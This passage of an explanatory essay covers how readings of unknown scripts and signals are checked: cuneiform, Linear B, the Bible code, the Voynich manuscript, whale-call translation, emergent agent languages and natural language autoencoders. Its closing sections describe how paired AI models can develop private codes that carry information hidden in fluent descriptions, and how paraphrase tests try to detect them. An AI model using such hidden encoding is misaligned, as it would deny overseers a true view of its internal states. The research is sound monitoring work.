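Two of the examiners, the Dean of St Paul's and the historian George Grote, called the agreement "very remarkable". Where the versions differed badly, the translators themselves had often marked the passage as doubtful. In a passage about hunting, Rawlinson translated the king's prey as wild buffaloes and Hincks as wild elephants, while Talbot left the word untranslated.

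Some of the agreement was weak evidence for the method. Cuneiform has separate signs for numbers, so matching numbers did not show that anyone had the syllables right. Rawlinson, Talbot and Oppert also spelled the 39 names of places and kings in the longer passage almost identically, but one of the examiners' reports pointed out that they had all adopted sign values from Rawlinson and Hincks. They would have agreed on the names even if those values were wrong.

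Their agreement about what happened is better evidence. Akkadian is related to Hebrew, and the translators used Hebrew to understand it. If the sign values had been wrong, the syllables would seldom have formed words that resembled Hebrew ones, and each translator would have had to make his own guesses. The agreement also answered the complaint about signs with several values. If every sign had two possible values and translators picked at random, two of them would choose the same values for ten signs in a row about once in 1,000 tries. The sealed packets mattered because a translator who had seen Rawlinson's version could have copied his choices without meaning to. But the four men had already learned from one another's publications, so the test would not have caught an error they all shared.

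The Dean and Grote declined to judge the earlier steps of the decipherment and left that to the public. *El desciframiento de la escritura cuneiforme* (Torres Torres, 2007) nevertheless dates the decipherment's official acceptance to 29 May 1857, the day they signed their report. Scholars have kept the basic reading. Oracc's *Tiglath-pileser I 01*, a modern online edition, also presents the text as a royal inscription of Tiglath-Pileser I.

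### A tablet that Ventris had not used

Palace clerks in Bronze Age Greece kept accounts on clay tablets in a script archaeologists call Linear B. Its decipherment depended on earlier work by two American scholars. Alice Kober found groups of words that began alike and ended differently, as words do in a language with case endings. Emmett Bennett worked out which signs were variants of one another. In 1951, according to Antigone's *Cracking the Code of Linear B* (2024), he published a full transcription of tablets from Pylos, a palace in south-western Greece where archaeologists had dug up about 600 of them in 1939.

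Michael Ventris, an English architect, used patterns like Kober's to arrange the signs in a grid before he knew how any of them sounded. Signs in the same row shared a consonant, and signs in the same column shared a vowel. This left him far fewer guesses to make, because in a grid with 15 rows and 5 columns, 15 consonants and 5 vowels give the sounds of all 75 positions. He guessed that some words on the tablets from Crete were names of Cretan towns, such as Knossos, and the sounds in those names filled in much of the grid. Greek words began to appear, although Ventris had long expected a language related to Etruscan. He announced the result on BBC radio in July 1952.

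His spelling rules were looser than the grid. The script leaves out many consonants at the ends of syllables and does not distinguish *l* from *r*. The signs *pa-te*, for example, can stand for *pater* (father) or *pantes* (all). A critic could say, much as critics had said of cuneiform, that such rules would let anyone find Greek in almost anything.

In May 1953 Carl Blegen, who had led the excavation at Pylos, wrote to Ventris about a tablet from the 1952 season. It listed vessels, with a drawing and a number after each description. Blegen had read it using Ventris's sound values for the signs.

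| Signs on the tablet | Meaning in Greek | Drawing beside them |
|---|---|---|
| *ti-ri-po-de*, with the number 2 | two tripods | a cauldron on three legs |
| *di-pa … qe-to-ro-we* | cup with four handles | a vessel with four handles |
| *di-pa … ti-ri-jo-we* | cup with three handles | a vessel with three handles |
| *di-pa … a-no-we* | cup without handles | a vessel with no handles |

The same signs stand beside both entries for a four-handled vessel, and they would do so whatever their sounds were. With the sound values Ventris assigned, those signs sound like an early Greek word for "four" (compare Latin *quattuor*), and "three" and "without" also appear in the right places. If his values had produced these three words in random order, they would still have fitted the drawings one time in six. The stronger evidence is that the values produced words about numbers of handles at all, on a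 tablet he had not used to work them out. Greek also has a special form for pairs, and *ti-ri-po-de* is in that form and has the number 2 after it.

The classicist Arthur Beattie was not persuaded. *PY Ta 641*, an encyclopedia article about the tablet, quotes his view that the match was "due to chance" and came from the many possibilities the system offered. His objection is reasonable for single words. *Di-pa*, for instance, has to be read as Homer's *depas*, a cup, although the first vowel is different. But loose rules only make it easier to find some Greek word for a group of signs, and a critic still has to explain why the words keep matching the drawings next to them. Beattie's printed text of the tablet left out the numbers, which hid the match between the number 2 and the word form used for pairs.

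Beattie also disputed the account of how the tablet was discovered and translated, and Blegen published a correction in 1959. Excavators unearthed the tablet in 1952, the year of Ventris's broadcast, so the claim that Ventris had not used it depended on the testimony of the people involved. Chadwick wrote in *The Decipherment and the Critics* that nobody had examined the 1952 tablets carefully before Blegen's letter, but he was Ventris's collaborator. A sealed copy of the sign values, like Talbot's packet, would have left less to dispute.

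More evidence came in 1955, when Chadwick was fitting broken tablets together in the museum at Heraklion in Crete. The University of Cambridge's *The Ventris-Chadwick Correspondence* recounts that he joined a tablet with drawings of horses to a fragment with the word *i-qo*, an early form of Greek *hippos*, "horse". The 2018 draft *How dysfunctional can an "archive" be?* notes that the sound values produce Greek "regularly, though far from invariably". Many of the words are personal names, which need not make sense in Greek, so the exceptions are less worrying than they may seem.

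### How the Bible code found its rabbis

In 1994 Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg claimed in the journal *Statistical Science* that the Hebrew text of Genesis contains hidden references to rabbis who lived millennia after its composition. They wrote out the book without spaces and looked for words spelled by letters at equal intervals. Taking every fiftieth letter, for example, mostly produces gibberish but occasionally produces a word. They searched for the rabbis' names and their dates of birth or death, measured how close each name was to its own date when the text was wound around a cylinder, and combined the distances into a score. They then shuffled the dates among the rabbis a million times to see how often chance gave a better score, and put the odds of getting their result by chance at about 1 in 60,000.

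The result baffled the journal's referees and looked like a success on unseen material. The statistician Persi Diaconis had asked for a test on new people, and the published figure came from a second list of 32 rabbis, compiled after the idea had been tried on a first list.

McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999), in *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, traced the result mainly to the choice of names. A famous rabbi may appear in Jewish literature under his own name, a nickname, an acronym or the title of a book, often with several spellings. Witztum and his co-authors had used fewer than half of the available names. Two of the critics made their own list for the same 32 rabbis, keeping 83 names, dropping 20 and adding 29. With the new list, Genesis gave nothing unusual, but an equally long stretch of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace* gave a result expected by chance one time in a million.

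This takes little freedom. Sixteen yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include a certain nickname, give 65,536 versions of an experiment. If their results were independent, the best version would typically reach odds of about 1 in 60,000 by luck alone. The real versions overlap, so more choices are needed. But the second list contained about 100 names, and a single name improved the result tenfold.

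Witztum objected that his side's list followed rules and that the critics' list broke them. McKay and colleagues replied that most of these rules first appeared nine or ten years after the lists, in a letter from the scholar who said he had chosen the names, and that the original list did not follow them consistently. They also tested many small changes to the experiment, such as other ways of writing dates, and nearly all weakened the result. If the pattern were really in Genesis, arbitrary choices should not favour it so consistently. McKay and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the data had been tuned to the test, but did not speculate about how.

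Their most direct check was to repeat the experiment with someone else choosing the names. They gave the 32 rabbis to Simcha Emanuel, a historian who had not seen the original list, and asked him to use his own judgement. With his names, chance would produce a result at least as good about 23 per cent of the time. A new set of 26 rabbis gave about 40 per cent. When Emanuel tried to follow the practices used in the original study's first list, the figure was 25 per cent. After the critics pointed out some differences in style and he revised the names, the overall figure fell to about 7 per cent, still far above 1 in 60,000.

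The supposed code also depends on every letter staying in place. Removing 50 letters at random eliminated the result for the second list. Even the Genesis fragments from the Dead Sea Scrolls that are closest to the modern text differ from it by about one letter in 1,200. At that rate, the whole book would differ by 65 letters. Some insertions and deletions would cancel out, but a precise letter code would be unlikely to survive centuries of copying.

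The second list was new, but somebody had to choose the names on it, which were also new. A test on unseen text works only if the interpreter has already fixed how to read it. Ventris had circulated his sign values privately among scholars before Blegen applied them, so he could not change them after learning what the drawings showed.

### Newbold and the cracks in the ink

The Voynich manuscript is an illustrated book in a script that nobody has convincingly read. Wilfrid Voynich, a book dealer, bought it in 1912 and came to believe that Roger Bacon, the thirteenth-century friar and philosopher, had written it. In the 1920s William Newbold, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, claimed to have worked out Bacon's cipher. He thought that each letter, when magnified, broke up into tiny shorthand strokes. He turned the strokes into letters and then rearranged the letters until they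 made Latin sentences.

Newbold's friend John Manly, a literary scholar who had experience with codes, wrote about the claim in 1921 without taking sides and published a refutation ten years later. The strokes were cracks that had formed as the ink dried. Since the cracks were everywhere, Newbold could choose which ones to count as writing, and he had no way to notice that he was choosing.

Rearranging the letters gave him still more freedom. Fifty letters in ordinary English proportions can be arranged in about 2¹⁷¹ different orders. By the reasoning in the previous section, roughly one in 2¹³³ of these should read as English, which leaves a few hundred billion sensible passages. The figures for Latin would differ, but they would still leave far too many readings. A longer text doesn't help, because each new block of letters can also be rearranged freely. With an ordinary cipher, by contrast,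 a text well beyond the unicity distance has only one sensible reading.

Evidence from outside the text later ruled out any solution that needs Bacon as the author, though it doesn't show what the text says. According to *Yet again the Voynich manuscript*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, the manuscript dates from between 1404 and 1438, more than a century after Bacon's death. People still propose new solutions. In 2017 Nicholas Gibbs proposed that each character stands for an abbreviated word, which again leaves the reader to decide which word. Hot Air's *Has the Voynich manuscript really been solved?* (2017) reports that his explanation of the solution itself took up only two paragraphs.

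### A message from Mars orbit

Decipherers can also read a message correctly and still not know what its sender meant by it. In May 2023 a European Space Agency (ESA) spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message for an art project called A Sign in Space. The artist Daniela de Paulis and a small group had composed it as if they were extraterrestrials. The group included a computer scientist, a poet and a radio engineer, according to Live Science's *Father-daughter team decodes 'alien signal' from Mars*. Three observatories on Earth picked up the signal. An online community of 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the raw radio data in ten days, according to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024).

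Decoding it took another year. Ken and Keli Chaffin, a father and daughter, ran simulations on the data and in June 2024 sent de Paulis the resulting image of five clusters of dots. The Independent's *Remember the ‘alien’ signal sent by Mars orbiter?* explains that the blocks in the image have 1, 6, 7 or 8 pixels, the atomic numbers of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. The clusters are diagrams of amino acids, which make up proteins.

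This reading would have been convincing even if nobody had known the answer, because a wrong decoding would almost certainly have produced scattered dots rather than five real molecules. The chemistry served the same purpose as the drawings on the Pylos tablet by giving the Chaffins a check independent of their own method. The designers could also confirm that the decoding was correct.

The message's meaning is still unclear. The decoded image moves, and the Chaffins do not know which way to run it. KVIA, a Texas television station, reports that in one direction the clusters break up and drift through space, and in the other a scrambled pattern comes together to form amino acids. The first could be a story about death and the second about the origin of life. The Chaffins have considered hundreds of interpretations, and the designers have said they do not plan to confirm or deny any of them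 soon. Without a second message or a sender whose behaviour anyone can watch, it is hard to see what could count against most of these interpretations.

The exercise does not prove that the purpose of a real alien message would be impossible to work out. De Paulis said in Green Bank Observatory's *when aliens call who will answer the phone* that she wanted to encourage multiple interpretations, so there may be no single right answer. The decoding was probably also easier than it would be with real aliens, because the designers knew how chemists on Earth draw molecules.

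### What the record leaves out

Historians remember the decipherments that succeeded and a few spectacular failures. Nobody has counted the attempts that people abandoned after years of work, so we cannot learn from the record how often a reading that passes a given check is wrong. Even the Pylos tablet reached Ventris through a kind of selection. Blegen had tried Ventris's sign values on some of the new tablets, and he sent the one that matched so well. The test would have been better if Blegen had named the tablets in advance and reported on all of them.

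A wrong reading may also survive because no new evidence turns up. In the seventeenth century the Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher published long mystical translations of Egyptian hieroglyphs. Other scholars could doubt them but not show in detail what was wrong until Jean-François Champollion deciphered the script in the 1820s with the help of the Rosetta Stone, which has the same decree in Egyptian and Greek.

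The successful decipherers also had much in common with the writers. Assyrian kings boasted about their wars, and the clerks at Pylos counted cups, so modern readers could recognise what these texts were for. The decipherers also knew languages related to the ones they were trying to read. Scholars can pronounce Etruscan, whose alphabet was adapted from Greek, but they understand only part of it because no well-known language is closely related to it.

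An AI system may write perfect English, but its activations have no known related language. Some of the decipherers' checks are still easier to run on an AI system than on a lost script, because researchers can get new signals from a model whenever they like. They can fix an interpretation first and then test it on thousands of new cases. Independent interpreters are harder to find, because people or models that learned from the same material may make the same mistakes. This is a particular problem when AI models agree with each other. It is also less clear what could replace the drawings at Pylos. A researcher who thinks that an activation stands for "three handles" needs evidence that does not depend on that interpretation.

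## Translating animals and invented languages without a dictionary

A program that translated whale calls into English could write fluent sentences even if it had misunderstood the calls. Engineers usually score a translation program by comparing its output with a human translation, but no human can translate whale calls. In *On Non-Interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) show how misleading fluency can be by having three language models translate a Wikipedia article from Santali, a language spoken mainly in eastern India. GPT-3.5 produced an essay about people and wild animals, GPT-4 an account of the Sarna religion, and GPT-5 a history of a railway line in the city of Patna. The article is about the railway, but a reader who knows no Santali could not tell that from the three translations.

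Asking a language model to rate the English doesn't solve the problem. A language model that rated whole-article translations on their own merits gave at least 90 out of 100 to more than 94 per cent of those by GPT-5 and by the weaker GPT-4o-mini. But many of GPT-4o-mini's highly rated translations scored close to zero when compared with the English version of the same article.

### The shuffle test

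Paradise and colleagues propose testing whether separately translated pieces fit together. They divide a conversation into turns and have the program translate each turn without seeing the others. A judge, which can be a person or a language model, then compares the translated turns in their true order with the same turns in a shuffled order and picks the version that reads more naturally. The score is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the true order, so guessing gives 0.5. For a conversation T with k turns,

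score = 1 − (1 / (k! − 1)) · Σ ρ(T, T_π),

where the sum runs over every wrong order π, and ρ is 1 if the judge prefers the shuffled version T_π and 0 if it prefers T. Six segments have 719 wrong orders, so the researchers sampled ten. They showed the judge each pair twice, swapping which version came first, because some models tend to choose by position.

A program that invents fluent translations should fail this test because it makes up each turn without access to what it made up for the others. When GPT-3.5 translated the railway article one paragraph at a time, its first paragraph was about forest fires, its second about a rebellion against the British, and its fifth about a thirsty crow that drops stones into a pot. Shuffling these paragraphs makes them no less coherent. Translating the turns separately is essential because a program given the whole conversation could invent a consistent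 story.

### Four turns by hand

Below is an imaginary four-turn conversation between a whale calf and its mother, adapted from the paper, with the output of three possible translators.

| Turn | Correct translation | Invention | Consistent mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Calf | "Mother, can we dive soon?" | "The squid were small today." | "Mother, can we sing soon?" |
| 2. Mother | "We came up only ten breaths ago." | "Your aunt has a new scar." | "We went quiet only ten waves ago." |
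| 3. Calf | "It was fifty." | "I like warm water." | "It was fifty." |
| 4. Mother | "Ten more breaths and we will." | "Somebody is coming from the north." | "Ten more waves and we will." |
| Score | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

In the correct translation, "It was fifty" corrects the mother's "ten breaths", so turn 3 has to follow turn 2. "We will" answers the calf's request, so turn 4 has to follow turn 1. Six of the 24 possible orders, including the true one, keep both links. A judge that relies on these links rejects the 18 orders that break at least one, and guesses when comparing the true order with each of the other five. On average it picks the true order in 20.5 of 23 comparisons, or 89 per cent. The invented sentences have no such links, so the judge guesses in every comparison.

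One conversation proves little, because even four unrelated sentences may read best in one particular order. About once in 24 conversations, that order will match the true one by chance, and an invented translation will get a perfect score. If the judge always has a firm preference, the scores of invented translations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their average over 100 conversations should be about 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.03. An average of 0.6 would be good evidence against pure invention.

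### How a wrong translator could pass

The third translator in the table always mistakes diving for singing and breaths for waves. These mistakes keep the links between turns intact, so it scores as well as the correct translation. Over many conversations, its translations might describe whales "singing" to catch squid, and an interpreter could notice the nonsense, as in the theory of Goldwasser and colleagues. But the shuffle test does not detect nonsense that stays the same whatever the order of the turns.

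A translator may even score higher by understanding less. Suppose a four-turn conversation opens with a greeting and closes with a farewell, and the translator recognises only those two turns and invents the rest. Only one wrong order, with the middle turns swapped, keeps the greeting first and the farewell last, so a judge would pick the true order about 98 per cent of the time. That is more often than for the correct translation of the conversation about diving. The score therefore depends on how clearly the translated turns show their order, and a few correct words can be enough to show it.

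Paradise and colleagues give a similar example, in which every segment begins with a higher number than the last and the translator gets only the numbers right. They point out that anyone who read the output would notice. The error would be harder to notice if the rest were fluent and nobody knew what whales talk about. The signals could also reveal their order by accident. If whales clicked faster as a dive approached, a translator could turn slow clicks into remarks about resting and fast ones into remarks about leaving. The topics would then be in the right order even though the translator had not decoded anything the whales said.

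A correct translator can also fail. If cows only call "I'm here" and "Where are you?" over and over, no order of the calls is better than another. Researchers have to test whether order matters much to sperm whales, which exchange short sequences of clicks called codas. *Rhythm of the Deep* (2026), a study of codas, points out that researchers cannot tell from the sound of one coda whether earlier codas help to predict the next.

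### Scores on languages that people can read

To see whether the score tracks accuracy, Paradise and colleagues tested it on texts that had reference translations. They took ten Wikipedia articles in each of ten languages with little text online, including Santali, Tulu and Yakut. Fifteen OpenAI models translated the first six paragraphs of each article, one paragraph at a time. The judge was GPT-5, which had picked the true order of paragraphs in ordinary English articles 96 per cent of the time. GPT-4 separately scored each translation from 0 to 100 against the English version of the article.

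Across the 1,500 translations, the two scores had a correlation of 0.54. Averaging removed much of the noise, which raised the correlation to 0.96 across the fifteen translators and 0.86 across the ten languages. The shuffle test is therefore much better at ranking translators than at checking a single translation. Ranking these translators was probably not very hard, since they ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and most measures of ability would put them in a similar order. Their average shuffle scores ran from roughly 0.8 to 0.95 and their average reference scores from roughly 30 to 70, so a translator could average 0.8 on the shuffle test and still translate poorly.

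The shuffle test can miss some translation errors. In the English version of the railway article, passenger trains ran until 1974 and goods trains until the early 1990s. In GPT-5's translation of the Santali version, passenger trains started in 1974 and goods trains in 1990. The Santali article may give these dates, because the two versions are not translations of each other. But if GPT-5 mistranslated them, the test could not detect it, because the paragraph would belong in the same place either way.

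The researchers also had GPT-5 invent ten languages meant to be as unlike human ones as possible. The speakers of one are groups of moving rocks that share a single mind and talk by shaking the ground. For these languages, the correlation was 0.78 across thirteen translators and 0.94 across languages. But the translators received a long description of each language and its speakers' culture, so this was not translation without a dictionary. GPT-5 also wrote the reference translations, judged the order and was one of the translators, so the scores may partly reflect what GPT-5 tends to rate as coherent.

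### Whether researchers need to interact with the animals

Paradise and colleagues argue that recordings alone may be enough in the early stages. They compare two ways of choosing a translator from a set of candidates. One uses n experiments on animals, and the paper generously assumes that each supplies one bit of information, so that n experiments can pick the best of 2ⁿ candidates. The other uses only recordings and picks the candidate with the lowest average loss on them. The loss is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how implausible a translation is. If a recording costs a fraction ε of an experiment, and researchers spend 1/c as much on recordings as they would on experiments, then with 99 per cent probability the extra loss is at most

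√(εc · (3/2 + 10/n)).

If one experiment costs as much as 2,400 recordings, researchers could collect 600,000 recordings for the price of 250 experiments. The translator they chose using them would have a loss at most about 0.05 higher than that of the best translator they could find with 1,000 experiments.

Nobody has that many recordings of codas. For *WhAM*, Paradise, Muralikrishnan and colleagues (2025) used about 10,000 recordings, collected over two decades, to train a program that generates artificial codas. If each recording counted as a separate observation, the theorem would guarantee an extra loss of at most 0.05 only for a choice among about 2,700 candidates. Specifying one of them takes about 11 bits, hardly enough to describe a translator for a complex language. Learning may go better in practice, because the theorem covers the worst case.

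More recordings will not help if the loss does not measure accuracy. If the loss is the shuffle test, for example, the translator that confuses diving with singing will score as well as the correct one. The paper acknowledges that interaction may still help with fine distinctions and with questions about what animals would do in situations that recordings don't cover.

### The language of cooperating AI agents

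With AI agents, researchers can record what each message was about. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents to play a game. The sender sees a photograph and sends six symbols from a set of 64, and the receiver tries to pick that photograph out of ten. The symbols mean nothing at first. After training, the receiver was right 71 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers chose the other nine photographs.

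The researchers then trained a translation program on the messages and on English photo captions, without pairing the two. The program learned partly by translating messages into English and back, a round trip that the next section examines for AI models' internal states. The researchers scored the translations with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image.

| Text compared with the photograph | CLIP score |
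|---|---|
| Captions written by people | 0.29 |
| Translated messages, best of four versions of the game | 0.19 |
| Translated messages, other three versions | 0.18 |
| Translated messages from untrained agents | 0.15 |

The best translations cover a little under a third of the distance between the untrained agents and the human captions. The gap of 0.04 is about twice the standard error, but in the weakest version it is only slightly larger than the standard error. Comparing the translations with the human captions on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of shared words and phrases, gives clearer evidence. The translations scored between 6 and 9, and those from untrained agents scored less than 0.1. These results support the claim that the messages carry information about the photographs and that the program recovers some of it.

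They do not show that the English has the same meaning as the message. The captions came from the same photo collection, so the program had already been exposed to the kinds of scene it contained, and "a man on a court with a tennis racket" will fit many sports photographs reasonably well. A harder baseline would match each translation with the wrong photograph from the collection. The program also added details, such as a computer mouse that was not in the picture. In a trial run on Chinese captions, it translated a caption about two zebras on a grassland as a description of a herd of elephants.

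A translation can match the human caption exactly and still be misleading. In one version of the game, all ten photographs showed the same kind of object, and Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents relied on features such as camera angle, background and size. The program translated one message from this version as "Two men are playing a video game together", which matched the human caption exactly. But the agents may have used the message for a type of background that such photographs often share. The ambiguity resembles that of Quine's rabbit, but researchers could test this alternative interpretation by showing the receiver similar backgrounds without people.

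Levy and colleagues suggest another test, which is to translate a message into English and back into symbols, then have the receiver assess how well the result preserves the original. This would show whether the translation kept what the receiver needs. For animals, the nearest equivalent is to play them a call.

### Playing sounds to animals

In a playback experiment, researchers play a sound from a loudspeaker and compare the animals' response with a prediction. They also play a control sound, since animals may react to any sudden noise. In the 2010 study *Bee Threat Elicits Alarm Call in African Elephants*, 14 of 15 elephant families moved away from the sound of bees, compared with 6 of 13 that heard white noise. If the type of sound made no difference, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the predicted direction about once in 115 times. The families that heard bees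 also moved further, an average of 72 metres compared with 32 metres for those that heard white noise.

This shows that elephants distinguish bees from white noise, but it does not interpret an elephant call. *African Elephant Alarm Calls Distinguish between Threats from Humans and Bees* (2014) came closer. The researchers played the voices of Samburu men, who live in the same region of Kenya, to 14 elephant families and found that the elephants' alarm calls in response to people differed from those in response to bees. Because the researchers staged the threat, they knew what had set off the calls.

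Critics often object that playback studies use too few different recordings, a problem biologists call pseudoreplication. Donald Kroodsma made this criticism of birdsong experiments in 1989, and it also applies to recent work. *Social Disruption Impairs Predatory Threat Assessment in African Elephants* (2022) analysed 93 playbacks of either one lion or three lions roaring, but used only eight recordings. If elephants react more to three lions, they may be reacting to something else about those recordings. *Male African Elephant (Loxodonta africana) Behavioral Responses to Estrous Call Playbacks* (2022) had mating calls from two females, but used only one female's call because early results suggested that males preferred her. The results may therefore apply to that female's call and not to mating calls in general.

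An animal may also respond weakly to a call because it has not learned what the call means. The lion study compared elephants in Amboseli, Kenya, with elephants in Pilanesberg, South Africa, a population founded by young survivors of culls. It concluded that this kind of disruption impairs elephants' ability to judge threats.

Playback can also harm animals. Paradise and colleagues cite experiments in which male sperm whales broke off dives and gathered when they heard killer whales, and song sparrows that kept hearing predators produced 40 per cent fewer young. They also describe marmosets that became temporarily friendlier after researchers played them friendly calls every day, so the test can create the behaviour it is meant to reveal. Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi of Tel Aviv University still think controlled experiments on animals' responses are necessary. According to Ynetnews' *'Talking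 to animals as people fantasize'*, they argue that AI models can generate examples of animal communication but lack its context.

Suppose a translator turns a certain coda into "let's dive". The table shows what each kind of check would probably find, depending on what the coda really is.

| What the coda is | Translated turns make more sense in order | Whales dive soon after it in recordings | Whales dive when researchers play it |
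|---|---|---|---|
| A proposal to dive | yes | yes | yes |
| A sound whales make before diving, which others ignore | probably | yes | no |
| A warning of danger at the surface | probably | yes | yes |
| A greeting | possibly | no | no |

Researchers can tell a proposal from a sound that whales ignore only by playing the coda to other whales. Playback isn't enough to tell a proposal from a warning, because researchers would have to know whether there was any danger when the whales produced the coda.

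### What researchers know about sperm whales

The best-supported claim about codas is that some of them mark which clan a whale belongs to. Clans have their own dialects, and these identity codas make up 35 to 60 per cent of the codas a clan produces, according to *Evidence of social learning across symbolic cultural barriers in sperm whales* (2023). In *'Weirdos of the sperm whale world'*, Simms (2026) reports that sperm whales in the Mediterranean may be splitting into two groups with separate dialects. Codas carry less reliable information about individuals. In *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026), one type, with two separate clicks followed by three together, did not reliably distinguish whales in the same family unit. Even a call that reliably marks identity may also convey other things, as a sentence does when spoken in a regional accent.

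Researchers have also found structure in the sound of the clicks. *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* sorted 1,214 codas into two classes by the number of strong frequency peaks, and its researchers compare these classes to the vowels *a* and *i*. They left out 161 codas, including 53 from three whales that had produced few codas and none of the *i* type. Leaving out whales that lack a pattern makes the pattern look more general than it is, although 53 codas are a small part of the total.

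Another study of these vowels, from April 2026, compares changes in click timing to the tones of Mandarin, which can change the meaning of a word. A Gizmodo report reposted on SoylentNews quotes the study's caveat that the meanings of sperm whale codas "have not been established".

The closest link so far between codas and events involves ships. In July 2026, Popular Science's *Sperm whales change how they communicate when ships are nearby* described an analysis of more than 1,000 codas from 15 whales. Near ships, the whales clicked faster and used more *a* vowels, and the researchers could predict from the codas whether a ship was present. These changes do not show that the whales were telling each other about ships. David Gruber, who leads the whale translation initiative Project CETI, compares them to the way people talk in a noisy bar, where the noise affects how they speak as well as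 what they discuss.

Gruber also says that the project's models are beginning to predict dives from whales' voices. That would be the kind of evidence in the table's third column, which would be the same whether the sound was a proposal, a warning or something other whales ignore. The linguist Gašper Beguš told reporters that the team hopes to understand about 20 expressions by 2031, including verbs for diving and sleeping. Those verbs are sensible ones to start with because an observer can see whether a whale dives or falls asleep.

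## Rebuilding the internal state from its description

An AI model's activations are numbers, so an interpreter has no words to start from. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each activation is a list of 3,584 numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to turn such lists into English. The work comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Chalnev, an independent researcher, developed a closely related method at about the same time.

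In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a verbalizer model writes a description of an activation, and a reconstructor model tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain much of the original's information, but it may still be false.

### How the pair learns to translate

The target is the model under study. The researchers record its activation at one word of a text, usually in a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and rescale it to length 1. The verbalizer, a copy of the target, receives a fixed instruction to describe an activation, with the recorded activation inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go. It writes a description of four or five short passages. The reconstructor is another copy of the target, cut off after the layer that the activation came from.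 It receives only the description, and a simple formula turns its activation at the end of the description into a guess at the original activation.

Plain copies of the target don't work, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models preliminary training. They cut texts off at random points, recorded the target's activation at the end, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to note what a language model would need to keep track of to predict what came next. For a passage of Korean history that broke off partway through the word "Joseon", Claude noted that the name needed completing and that the passage was a formal chronicle. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to produce such notes from activations and the reconstructor to produce activations from the notes. Claude saw the text but not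 the activation, so the notes are guesses about what the target might represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

After the warm start, the two models train together. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each description. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that led to the smallest reconstruction errors, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring its guesses closer to the originals. The procedure never compares a description with the text that the target was processing.

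The procedure does not require readable English either. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the rebuilt activations kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also added a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's next-word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Šekrst and Geld point out that the warm start and the penalty keep the descriptions in fluent English, so their fluency is no sign that they are accurate.

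### Measuring a rebuild

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this error with that of always guessing the mean activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Guessing the mean every time gives an FVE of 0, and a perfect rebuild gives 1. Suppose activations had only two numbers and the target processed four texts:

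| Subject of the text | Activation | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 |
| Law courts | (−1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 |
| Cooking | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 |
| Football | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | 0 |

The errors average 0.30. The four activations have a mean of (0, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 1 from it, so the FVE is 1 − 0.30/1 = 0.70.

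For real activations, the warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the training time raised the FVE by roughly the same amount, so progress slowed. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

The descriptions also became more informative with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on cases where they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation made it clear. Scores improved on all the tests, but sometimes only a little. On a classification test, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

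### Looking for a private code

Two models that train together can develop a private code, as the agents in the photograph game did. To check for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their passages and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Cutting them to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but shortening also removes information. The researchers concluded that they had little evidence of a code.

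Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached a similar conclusion about a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A model from outside the pair reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning. The median rewording rotated the rebuilt activation by 2.1 per cent of the angle produced by substituting a different conversation's description. Shuffling the words rotated it by 15 per cent of that angle, so the pair relied more on word order than on particular words. About one rewording in 20 rotated it by more than 25 per cent of that angle, and nothing in the wording showed which ones would.

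Codes can appear, though. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained toy NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes with blanks to fill in, so the correct content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. For example, an NLA might use "mirror" whenever the story contained a lamp. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the rebuild fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims still affected it. It is unclear how often such codes appear outside small, artificial worlds.

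Rewording tests can find a code that depends on exact words, but they may miss one that depends on consistently wrong meanings, because a paraphrase of a false statement is still false.

### How many of the claims are false

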